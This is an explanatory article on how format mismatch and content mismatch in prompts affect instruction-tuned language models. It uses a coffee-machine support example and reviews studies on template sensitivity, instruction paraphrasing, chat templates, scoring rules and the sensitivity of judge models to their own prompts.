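# Prompt shift and distribution shift in instruction-tuned language models

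## What format mismatch and content mismatch are

An instruction-tuned language model, the kind behind most chat assistants, first learns to continue text and is then trained further on pairs of instructions and good responses. The prompts people give the model (the text it receives as input) can differ from the training instructions in layout or wording, which is called format mismatch or prompt shift, or in subject matter, which is called content mismatch or distribution shift. Both can happen at once.

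Format mismatch and content mismatch need different fixes. Someone who has identified a format mismatch can often restore the original layout with a few lines of code. A content mismatch, such as a question about an unfamiliar subject, may require facts or skills that changing the layout can't supply.

### Instruction tuning and what goes into a prompt

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is good at continuing a document and unreliable at doing what somebody asks. Instruction tuning corrects this, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce reference answers. For a prompt x and a reference answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

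−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Training makes each token of the reference answer more probable, given the prompt x and the answer tokens before it. The loss does not distinguish the words in x that state the question from those that are only layout, so the model can learn to associate a good answer with either.

Suppose a company that sells coffee machines wants an assistant to answer its customers. It fine-tunes a model on a few thousand old enquiries and its support staff's replies. The enquiries all came through a web form, so every training prompt has the same three lines, beginning "Model:", "Problem:" and "Question:". Every prompt is also about a coffee machine.

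Chat software wraps each message a customer types in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens and role labels, before the model receives it. A typical template has a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. Model families use different markers, and customers never see them. A programmer who uses the wrong family's template changes the prompt even if the wording of the question stays the same.

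Applications also add material to the input. Retrieval means searching a store at the time of use and adding what turns up. For example, the coffee company's software might look up the manual for the customer's machine and paste in the page on leaks. A demonstration is a worked example placed in the prompt before the question, consisting of an input and its answer, such as an old enquiry and the reply that solved it. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "query" for the question that follows the demonstrations, and "in-context learning" for a model's ability to pick up a task from them with no change to its weights. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, like those a model converts tokens into, rather than words. Training sets the vectors' values, commonly without changing the model's own weights. The software puts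 these vectors before the input, in place of written instructions or alongside them. Retrieval can fetch documents, demonstrations or soft prompts.

### A prompt as a format applied to content

We can write a prompt as x = f(c), where f is the format and c is the content. The content consists of the subject, the facts needed for an answer, the kind of task and its difficulty. The format is everything that can change while the question stays the same, including special tokens, layout, separators, field names and the wording of the instruction.

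*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on making models less sensitive to phrasing, describes instruction tuning as starting from raw examples, each an input with its label. A template turns each example into a textual instruction and an expected response, so ten templates turn one example into ten training prompts with the same content. The differences between templates can be tiny. The five templates in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) differ in details such as whether they use "Answers" or "ANSWERS", a single or double colon, and "A." or "A)" to mark an option. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) has one template for school mathematics problems that puts "Q:" before the problem and another that puts "Question:" before it and "Answer:" on the line below.

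Some templates, though, change the content as well as the format. While preparing his data, Sadrieh removed templates that turned an example into a different task, such as one that turned sentence-completion problems from HellaSwag into topic classification. He also removed templates that nobody could answer from the prompt alone. In one of these, the question was where the Eiffel Tower is, and the target answer was "other location", a category name that doesn't appear in the prompt. The coffee company would have the same problem with a customer who writes "mine drips, what now?" in a chat window, because without the "Model:" line the message lacks a fact that the answer depends on.

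Training prompts have a distribution of formats and a distribution of contents, and so do the prompts a model receives in use.

- **Format mismatch:** the distribution of f differs between training and use, while that of c is the same. Coffee-machine owners start to write in a chat window instead of the web form.
- **Content mismatch:** the distribution of c differs, while that of f is the same. The company starts to sell vacuum cleaners, and their owners fill in the old web form.

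A prompt is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A coffee-machine question that no customer has asked before is still in-distribution if it resembles earlier questions the way they resemble each other.

The definitions treat f and c separately, so they can miss a change in how formats and contents are combined. Suppose every coffee question in the training set came through the web form and every kettle question came through chat. If customers then swap channels, the mix of formats and the mix of contents can both stay the same, even though every prompt is now a combination that never appeared in training. The definitions assume that format and content vary independently, and anyone who designs a test has to ensure this deliberately.

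"Training" here means instruction tuning. This choice matters because a layout that is absent from the fine-tuning data may be common in the much larger pretraining data. The taxonomy in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) allows for this, since it describes shifts as differences between the distributions of the test data, the training data and potentially the pretraining data.

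A mismatch is a difference between two sets of prompts, and it does not necessarily do harm. Whether it lowers accuracy is an empirical question. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to produce random numbers that follow a stated probability distribution, using one template for every training prompt. It then tested them with prompts that reworded the request, put it in JSON (a structured data notation), or placed an irrelevant sentence about the weather before it. For all 12 models, the fine-tuned versions at their worst still beat the original model at its best. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) found the opposite when it fine-tuned a model on a single template for Japanese test sets and then tested it on other templates. On two of the sets, the model's accuracy varied greatly depending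 on whether the template required letters or numbers as answers.

### When the right answer itself changes

Suppose next that the company extends its warranty from two years to three. A customer fills in the same web form about the same coffee machine and asks how long the warranty lasts. The assistant's old answer is now wrong because the correct response to the prompt has changed. Since f and c have not changed, this is neither a format mismatch nor a content mismatch.

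Statistics has standard names for the difference. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in only the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the conditional distribution of answers given each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, as it did with the warranty. The same work also defines label shift, in which the mix of answers, p(y), changes while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Format mismatch and content mismatch are both covariate shifts, provided that the right answer to each prompt doesn't change. The standard terms therefore distinguish the outdated fact from the other two cases, but they don't distinguish an unfamiliar layout from an unfamiliar subject.

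Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, extend the idea to prompts in a setting simple enough for exact statements. Each prompt lists numerical inputs with outputs from a linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. They define "covariate shift over prompts" as a change in the inputs at test time, say from mostly positive to negative numbers, while the outputs are still generated in the same way. Training on exact outputs and testing on outputs with random noise falls outside this definition, because the noise changes the best possible prediction for a given prompt as well as the prompts themselves. With exact outputs, the best prediction comes from an ordinary least-squares fit. With noisy outputs, it comes from ridge regression, a fit that pulls its coefficients towards zero. Mao and colleagues similarly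 classify added noise as "task shift", which they describe as a concept shift.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz argue that a model can do worse on unfamiliar prompts, even when the right answers have not changed, because training determines its behaviour only on the kinds of prompts it was trained on. On other prompts, two models with equally perfect training scores can disagree, and what they do depends on their architecture and how they were optimised. In Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's experiments, small transformers (the architecture of current language models) did somewhat worse when the average input moved from 0 to 2 in each of ten dimensions, and failed when it moved to 4. These transformers were trained on lists of numbers rather than text. Mao and colleagues warn that the correspondence between such set-ups and real language models remains unclear, so the results are better evidence for the general explanation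 than for the size of any effect in a chat assistant.

### Four cells

To find out how much each mismatch lowers accuracy, a tester has to measure accuracy for all four combinations of old or new format and old or new content. The table below gives invented numbers for the coffee company.

| Accuracy, % (invented) | Old content: coffee machines | New content: vacuum cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Old format: web form | 90 | 60 |
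| New format: chat message | 70 | 30 |

The new format alone lowers accuracy by 90 − 70 = 20 points, and the new content alone lowers it by 90 − 60 = 30. If the two losses added up, accuracy on chat messages about vacuum cleaners would be 90 − 20 − 30 = 40%. It is actually 30%. The 60-point drop therefore consists of 20 points from format, 30 from content and 10 from their interaction, the extra loss that appears only when both are new.

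Because format and content interact, the benefit of fixing one depends on the other. If the company's software rewrites chat messages into the three lines of the web form, accuracy on vacuum cleaners rises by 30 points, from 30 to 60, but accuracy on coffee machines rises by only 20. The size of the interaction also depends on how the two effects are combined. Adding the separate losses gives an extra loss of 10 points. Multiplying the proportions kept gives a larger one. The new format keeps seven ninths of the accuracy and the new content keeps two thirds, which together would leave about 47%, so the extra loss is about 17 points.

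Without the two middle figures, the company would know only that accuracy fell from 90 to 30 when it launched its vacuum cleaners and its chat window on the same day. The chat window could have caused the whole drop, or the vacuum cleaners could have, or each change could be harmless alone and only the combination fail. No amount of extra data from those two conditions would show which explanation is right, because the new format and the new product always appear together in that data.

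Tests of this kind are common, often for good reasons. Sadrieh evaluates his models on unseen examples from the training tasks with the training templates (the top-left cell), and on 11 datasets of unseen tasks, each with its own templates (the bottom-right cell). This design lets him compare training methods under equal conditions, but it doesn't separate the effects of format and task on the gap between the two results. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' outputs, has a related limit. Each test item appears under only one pair of wordings, so any comparison between templates also compares the items that went with them. The paper therefore compares only the two wordings of each item and doesn't claim that one template is more stable than another.

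To fill in the missing cells, the tester rewrites old web-form questions as chat messages and puts vacuum-cleaner questions into the form, without adding or removing any facts. The content cell also needs a check for difficulty, because vacuum-cleaner questions might be harder, and then even a model trained on them would score below 90. Measuring how much of the 30 points is due to unfamiliarity requires a second model with vacuum cleaners in its training data.

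Interactions also turn up at a much finer grain, between a template and a single question. Consider two templates and two questions, where the first template gets only the first question right and the second template only the second. Both templates score 50%, so on the average they look interchangeable, and yet the choice of template decides every answer. Sadrieh measures this with a fraction:

The measure is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the gap between the best and worst templates' averages over the dataset. The denominator is the gap between each question's own best and worst templates, averaged over all questions.

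In the example, the first gap is 0 and the second is 1, so the fraction is 100%. If one template were best for every question and another were worst for every question, the fraction would be 0%. Across his 11 test datasets and four base models, it averages 54%. It ranges from 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates do badly throughout, to above 70% on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The fraction can be high even when the effect is small, and it comes only from comparisons within single datasets, so it does not estimate the 10 points in the table. It does suggest that the overall effect of a new format is an average of quite different effects on individual questions.

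### What papers mean by "prompt shift"

"Prompt shift" has no settled meaning. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the narrow sense of a new format around old questions. In the paper, a model answers a multiple-choice question only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, which is chosen on labelled questions so that at most 10% of the answers it gives should be wrong. The "prompt shift" test keeps the school science questions and the threshold but changes the template. For the model Qwen3-4B, a formal academic phrasing left the error rate at 7.8%, close to the original 7.3%, while a template that called for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3%. The new template differs from the data used to set the threshold, rather than from the model's training data, but the test still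 illustrates format mismatch.

They test "domain shift" separately, by applying a threshold from one set of questions to another. This changes the format as well as the subject, because the source questions, from a benchmark of academic subjects called MMLU-Pro, have ten answer options and the science questions have four.

Elsewhere, "prompt shift" means a change of content. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) studies models that learn which of two summaries people prefer, and it uses "prompt shift" for training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. It distinguishes this change in input from "response shift", a change in output in which a different model writes the responses. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses "natural prompt distribution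 shift" still more broadly, for any measurable change in what users send after deployment, and its example pairs differ in topic, length, layout and language. A reader who sees that "prompt shift" lowered accuracy therefore has to look up what the experimenters changed, whereas "format mismatch" and "content mismatch" name the kind of change.

### Borderline cases

Some changes are hard to classify as either format mismatch or content mismatch, usually because one edit alters both how a prompt looks and what the model needs to answer it.

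A change of language is the hardest case to classify. A customer who asks in German about the same leak in the same machine is asking the same question, so by the strict definition only the format has changed. But answering now requires knowing German, which is a skill, and skills count as content. It also matters which text changes language. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) studies reward models, which score how good a response to a prompt is, and distinguishes shifts in the prompt, in the response and in both. A translated test fits best in its own row, next to the four cells.

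Renaming the answer options can be treated as a change of format. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) changes the labels for film reviews from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", and classes this as a prompt distribution shift because the meaning of the task stays the same. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) defines a prompt as a template together with one target word for each class, which also makes renaming a matter of format. Both treatments hold as long as the prompt or ordinary usage makes clear what each word means. If the prompt said that "good" stood for a negative review, the model would have to follow an arbitrary rule, which is closer to a new task. If "good" stood for a negative review and the prompt did not say so, the right answer would have changed with no sign of it in the input,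 which is concept shift. Renaming the movement commands in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, raises the same difficulty. Sadrieh has a useful check for milder cases. He calls two templates "label-consistent" if they assign the same expected response to every example. Templates that use "positive" and "good" for the same class fail this check even though the words mean the same, so a drop in accuracy may come from the question's new wording or from the new word that the model has to produce.

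Demonstrations change the layout of a prompt and can also add information. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts inserting three worked examples as one of its five prompt variants, alongside moving the instruction in front of the question. That is reasonable when the examples show only what an answer should look like, but an old enquiry about the same leak the customer describes may contain the answer. Demonstrations can also come from a different distribution than the query, as when three coffee-machine enquiries precede a question about a vacuum cleaner. Mao and colleagues call this "query shift". To isolate the effect of format, a tester can keep the same demonstrations in every condition and vary only their layout.

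Prompt length alone doesn't determine whether a change is one of format or content. The sentence about the weather in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* lengthens a prompt without changing the request, whereas a pasted page of a manual also adds facts. A request to reason step by step adds a few words to the prompt and possibly hundreds to the output, so the model does more work before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* treats that as a format change too, and allows up to 256 tokens for the reply. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) distinguishes changes by size. It treats typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms as variations of one grading prompt, but a full rewrite or a new order for the grading criteria as effectively a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test.

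## Tests that change the prompt's form and keep the question

The usual way to measure the effect of format is to give a trained model the same questions in several formats and compare the scores. The coffee company could take 500 old enquiries, write each one as a web form, an email and a chat message, and run all 1,500 prompts through its assistant. If the assistant gets 90% of the web forms right, 82% of the emails and 70% of the chat messages, the spread (the best score minus the worst) is 20 points.

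Every format carries the same questions, so harder questions or a new subject can't explain the spread in scores. The spread shows that the assistant's score is sensitive to format, but not that the assistant does badly on chat messages because it never saw any in training. Chat messages might be harder for any model to follow, or the marking program might miss correct answers that are phrased casually. A tester can't attribute the spread to distance from the training format without knowing that format, and companies that sell models seldom publish their training prompts.

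### Punctuation, spacing and numbering

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They describe a format as a series of fields, each with a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Their software generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. It never replaces a field's name with a synonym, which might alter the meaning. They drew 10 formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and kept the same demonstrations in the same order throughout.

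The median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points. The largest figure in the paper's abstract, 76 points, is weak evidence about chat assistants because it comes from LLaMA-2-13B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning that was given demonstrations in the prompt. The instruction-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The two medians are not directly comparable, because Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a spread can only stay the same or grow as testers add formats. Going from 10 formats to 20, for example, should widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. LLaMA-2-70B, a larger pretrained model, had a median spread of 17.1 points in the same 320-format search. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much less sensitive than LLaMA-2-70B, but still clearly sensitive.

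One task was to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would get 25%, so the colons probably biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

Sclar and colleagues also made two small edits in a row to a format and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the share expected by chance. That share might be larger if accuracy declined smoothly with distance from a familiar layout, although random edits do not necessarily move steadily away from one. A format that suited one model did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time.

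### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write 5,044 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks, and accepted 4,395 after checking them by hand. For another 14 tasks they used human-written paraphrases. They tested 16 open instruction-tuned models in the main experiment and four OpenAI models in a smaller one.

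Replacing a single word or adding quotation marks could change a model's score greatly. In a task that asks for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL by 46. These are two sizes of one model family, instruction-tuned on the same collection of prompts, so distance from the training wording alone should not have moved their scores in opposite directions. When Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two words was longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%.

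Such changes can reorder a league table of models. Mizrahi and colleagues measure how far the templates agree on the order with Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of templates, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across the templates, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every template gives the same order, which puts the sums as far apart as possible, and 0 if the orders cancel out and the sums are equal. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

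Some of the reshuffling may be noise, because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each template on 100 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, a random sample of that size gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Chance can therefore change the order of models with similar accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 4% to 70%.

The spread also doesn't show where most formats fall between the best and the worst. On a rhyming task, Vicuna-13B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 15% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum for developers who can choose one fixed template for a product, and the average for anyone who wants to know how well a model handles varied wording. The coffee company could use the maximum for its web form but would need the average for its chat window.

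Mizrahi and colleagues considered whether the models' training data might have included some of the paraphrases. The instructions for the 14 extra tasks were written by hand after the models were trained, so no model can have seen them. The rankings still varied, with W between 0.32 and 0.91, and some wordings worked much better than others. This result doesn't show whether wordings the models had seen would have worked even better.

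### Comparing instructions seen and unseen in training

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested Flan-T5, T0++ and Alpaca, whose training instructions are public. They took the seen instructions from the training collections and asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new ones for the same tasks. The abstract lists 319 instructions and over 80 tasks, but the main experiments use only 160 new instructions and 71 tasks, 57 from the academic benchmark MMLU and 14 from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of problems.

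In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, all five models scored lower on average with the new instructions, losing between 2.2 and 5.6 points, with a mean of 3.8. The paper's text gives larger losses, over five points on average and 6.9 for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, but its results table shows 2.2 for that model. A later version of the paper adds significance tests, and the loss is statistically significant for every model except T0++.

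The averages combine very different results. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, but Alpaca-7B lost 15.7 on multiclass classification. Scores also varied more across new instructions. On BIG-bench Lite's question-answering tasks, the standard deviation for the larger Flan-T5 rose from 1.8 points to 8.5.

Sun and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that the students simply wrote worse instructions than the ones in the training collections. On seven BIG-bench datasets, they gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions that it had seen in training but that belonged to a different task with the same kind of output. When the task was to identify the language of a sentence, for example, the instruction was to name the category that four words belong to. On average, the model did better with these wrong but familiar instructions than with the correct new ones. Better writing can't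 explain this, because the familiar instructions described the wrong task. The model could presumably work out the task from the question and the list of options, and familiar wording helped it more than an accurate description did.

Sun and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of new and seen instructions. The model lost less accuracy on new instructions whose representations were closer to that of a seen one. The MMLU instructions were the closest, and the losses on them were small. This would be expected if the losses came from a mismatch with the training format, but it is weaker evidence than the wrong-instruction test because MMLU and BIG-bench Lite also differ in subject and kind of task.

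Among Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the performance gap between seen and unseen instructions did not shrink with size. According to the paper's later version, demonstrations in the prompt narrowed the gap slightly on average, but the effect depended heavily on which demonstrations the testers picked. To reduce the gap, Sun and colleagues trained a soft prompt with an added loss term that pulls the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions closer together.

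These are small models from 2021 to 2023, so the figures should not be applied to current assistants. The experiment's advantage is that it compares prompts from the training collection with prompts from outside it.

### Training and testing with chat templates

A tester can also control the training format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on a large public set of instructions and varied the format in training and at inference (when the finished model produces answers). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), following explicit instructions (IFEval), writing working Python code (HumanEval), knowledge (MMLU and WebQuestions), and identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (WSC273).

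| Training format | Inference format | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | WebQuestions | HumanEval | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | Benchmark's own | 26.2 | 18.0 | 54.1 | 9.2 | 25.6 | 81.7 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 39.4 | 30.9 | 48.7 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 74.0 |
| Chat template | Plain instruction | 23.9 | 16.5 | 48.8 | 8.9 | 30.5 | 79.1 |
| Plain instruction | Plain instruction | 43.6 | 31.4 | 51.0 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 77.3 |
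| Chat template, with one third plain text | Chat template | 39.7 | 31.8 | 49.1 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Not stated | Chat templates picked at random | 43.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 5.7 | 26.2 | 74.7 |

The second and third rows show the same model with the same weights. Removing the chat template at inference lowered its score by 15.5 points on GSM8K and 14.4 on IFEval, leaving it slightly below the model with no instruction tuning. The model in the fourth row, which was trained on plain instructions, did well with a plain prompt, so the plain format alone does not explain the drop. On these two benchmarks, the gains from instruction tuning seem to have depended on the template used in training.

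The experiment didn't test a model trained on plain instructions with the chat template. If the effects of training format and inference format on GSM8K simply added up, that model would score 39.4 + 43.6 − 23.9, or about 59%. Any lower score would mean that matching the two formats helps in itself. That explanation is plausible because 59% would be far above every other score in the table, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

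Matching the template made almost no difference on MMLU, where the chat-trained model scored 48.7% with it and 48.8% without. Yun and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy depends mainly on what a model learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, the model with no instruction tuning did best on both knowledge benchmarks. The kind of answer may also matter. MMLU requires only a choice among options, whereas GSM8K and IFEval require a longer response, which instruction tuning teaches a model to write. Yun and colleagues also class WebQuestions as insensitive to format, but the chat-trained model's score there, though low, more than doubled from 3.5% to 8.9% when they removed the template.

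On HumanEval, the model scored 14 points higher with the mismatched prompt. Yun and colleagues argue that a chat template only adds noise to a coding problem, which already has plenty of structure (such as a function header and a description). The fourth row of the table contradicts this. The model there also received no template, but it scored 12.8%, less than half the 30.5% that the chat-trained model scored with the same plain prompt. A different explanation is that HumanEval runs the model's output as code, and a model in its familiar format may reply as an assistant would, with an introduction or a restated function that breaks the program. In an unfamiliar format, the same model may just continue the code. Yun and colleagues don't test this explanation.

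The last row is hard to explain by a match between training and inference templates. Templates picked at random from a pool of chat formats gave the best score on GSM8K and beat every other condition on IFEval by more than 20 points. Yun and colleagues say the templates varied at inference but don't specify the training format for this row. If the model was trained only on the standard template, mostly mismatched prompts did better than matched ones. If it was trained on several, the result may come from that variety. Either way, the claim that matching the training template matters most rests on one small model, and the last row is a large exception to it.

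Yun and colleagues found that chat templates usually reduce the variety of a model's responses. They gave five existing instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without their chat templates, sampled many responses, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning or topic. Responses varied more without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, the average distance in meaning between two responses was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

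They also replaced the special tokens with meaningless lookalikes, such as invented tags around the word "user". The responses stayed much less varied than with a plain prompt. A prompt that resembles the training template can trigger some of the same behaviour, so it is difficult to judge how far a new format is from a familiar one by comparing tokens alone.

The template improves quality in exchange. When a separate reward model selected the best of several responses, the chat-trained model won more often with its template than without it. But the model trained on plain instructions did even better, and on most tasks its responses were more varied than those of the chat-trained model with its template. The quality benefit doesn't seem to require special tokens, as long as the prompt uses the training format.

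### How much of the spread comes from the marking

Each of these tests relies on a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this rule often causes the spread in scores. For example, a model might explain a character's behaviour with "he was jealous" under one template and "out of envy" under another. A rule that counts matching words scores these answers differently, even though they mean the same thing.

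Hua and colleagues tested seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the models once with the usual rules and once with a judge, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They also report a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for the judged scores, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can be at most about 2.5 points apart, so the intended figure may be 1.7 points.

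Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. On ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for four open models. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long stories, it rose to 0.87, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting value is 0.59 in the results table and 0.40 in the text.

The problem is poor scoring rules, not rule-based scoring in general. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. An earlier result from Sclar and colleagues supports this. When they required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single small edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they picked the valid option to which the model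 gave the highest probability.

This objection is serious for Mizrahi and colleagues, who scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching. It also shows that a headline like "25% to 90%" can greatly exaggerate how much a model's knowledge depends on the prompt. But Hua and colleagues' conclusion that sensitivity is "largely an artifact" goes further than their evidence.

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, while the judge scores the model's written answer. Changing the scoring method therefore also changed the model's task. A template that shifts the probabilities of the letters A to D affects the model, even if its written answer would stay the same.

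Sensitivity also remained on harder material. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 with the judge. Human annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was correct depended on the template for 27% of all the questions and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. They are the kind of interaction between templates and questions that Sadrieh's fraction measures.

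### When the judge's own prompt changes

A judge is a language model with its own prompt, so its verdicts may depend on the prompt's wording. *JudgeSense* tests 25 judges, including 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Each judge assesses each item under two wordings of the instruction. One wording might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate".

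Judges can also contradict themselves when the prompt stays exactly the same. *JudgeSense* therefore repeats each prompt and takes the difference between two rates of agreement:

ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated)

When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rating to 91.6% of items when the prompt was repeated and 73.6% when it was reworded, a drop of 18 points. On average across judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for which of two responses people would prefer, and 3.4 for which of two passages is more relevant. After an adjustment for similarities among judges from the same company, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceed the 2 points that the benchmark treats as practically important.

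Newer models were not always less sensitive to rewording. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points on factual accuracy and 6.2 on coherence when the instructions were reworded, while the much older Llama 3 8B lost 11.4 and 33.2, but Claude Opus 4.7's loss on coherence was close to the average. No independent raters confirmed that the two instructions in each pair call for the same judgement, and a small change in phrasing could alter what a coherence rating of 3 means. Some of the disagreement may therefore be a reasonable response to a slightly different request.

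Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that switching to an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The test used only ten questions and two older OpenAI models, and Yagubyan chose pairs of responses of similar quality, for which verdicts are unstable even when the template stays the same. In the main experiment, which used 29 questions and an unchanged prompt, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority.

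These findings don't overturn Hua and colleagues' main result. They kept the judge's prompt essentially fixed while varying the prompts of the models under test, so a different wording for the judge could have shifted the scores but can't explain why they were so close together. Unlike the judges in *JudgeSense*, their judge also had a reference answer to compare with, and replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge. The judge's wording poses a greater risk when the judge rates something open-ended, such as coherence, and when two research groups word the judge's instructions differently and then compare scores.

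*JudgeSense* measures how consistently 2026 models judge, not how accurately they answer questions, so its results can't serve as an update to the 2023 spreads.

### When software has to read the answer

Testers sometimes need strict marking. Suppose the coffee company's software books a technician only when the assistant's reply begins with "Yes". A customer would understand "It sounds as though you need one", but the software would not book a technician. An exact-match score measures how often the bookings work, and a lenient judge would overestimate that rate.

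Recent models still produce replies that software can't use. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to return one label from a small set. On the relevance task, 22.4% of the outputs from the model listed as Claude Sonnet were malformed, compared with 9.2% for Gemma 4 31B. *JudgeSense* counts refusals separately and reports a rate of 24.7% for the Claude model on this task.

The company can separate the two problems by marking every reply twice, once for whether a person would accept it and once for whether the software can act on it. Suppose people accept 90% of the replies to web forms and 88% of the replies to chat messages, while the software can act on 90% and 70%. The software's score is 20 points lower for chat messages, but people's acceptance is only 2 points lower, so the other 18 points come from the form of the reply. A more tolerant parser could recover those 18 points without changing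 the model.

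## Training experiments that vary the instructions and the task separately

Tests on finished models rarely show why a score depends on format. Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can hold the instructions and the task constant during training, then change one and see whether performance drops.

### Why a model can ignore a constant prompt

Suppose the coffee company puts the line "Warranty: two years" at the top of every training prompt, and its old replies quote that period correctly. A model can learn to reproduce the replies either by copying the period from the line or by writing "two years" whenever a customer asks about the warranty. Both methods give the same replies to every training prompt, so they have the same loss. If the company later changes the line to "three years", the first method gives the new period and the second still gives the old one.

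More generally, each prompt has a part that never changes, u₀, and a part that does, sᵢ. With yᵢ as the reference answer, the SFT loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | u₀, sᵢ)

Every probability in the sum is conditional on u₀, so the loss does not measure p(y | u₁, s), the probability of the model's answers under a different instruction u₁. This is a special case of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's argument about unfamiliar prompts.

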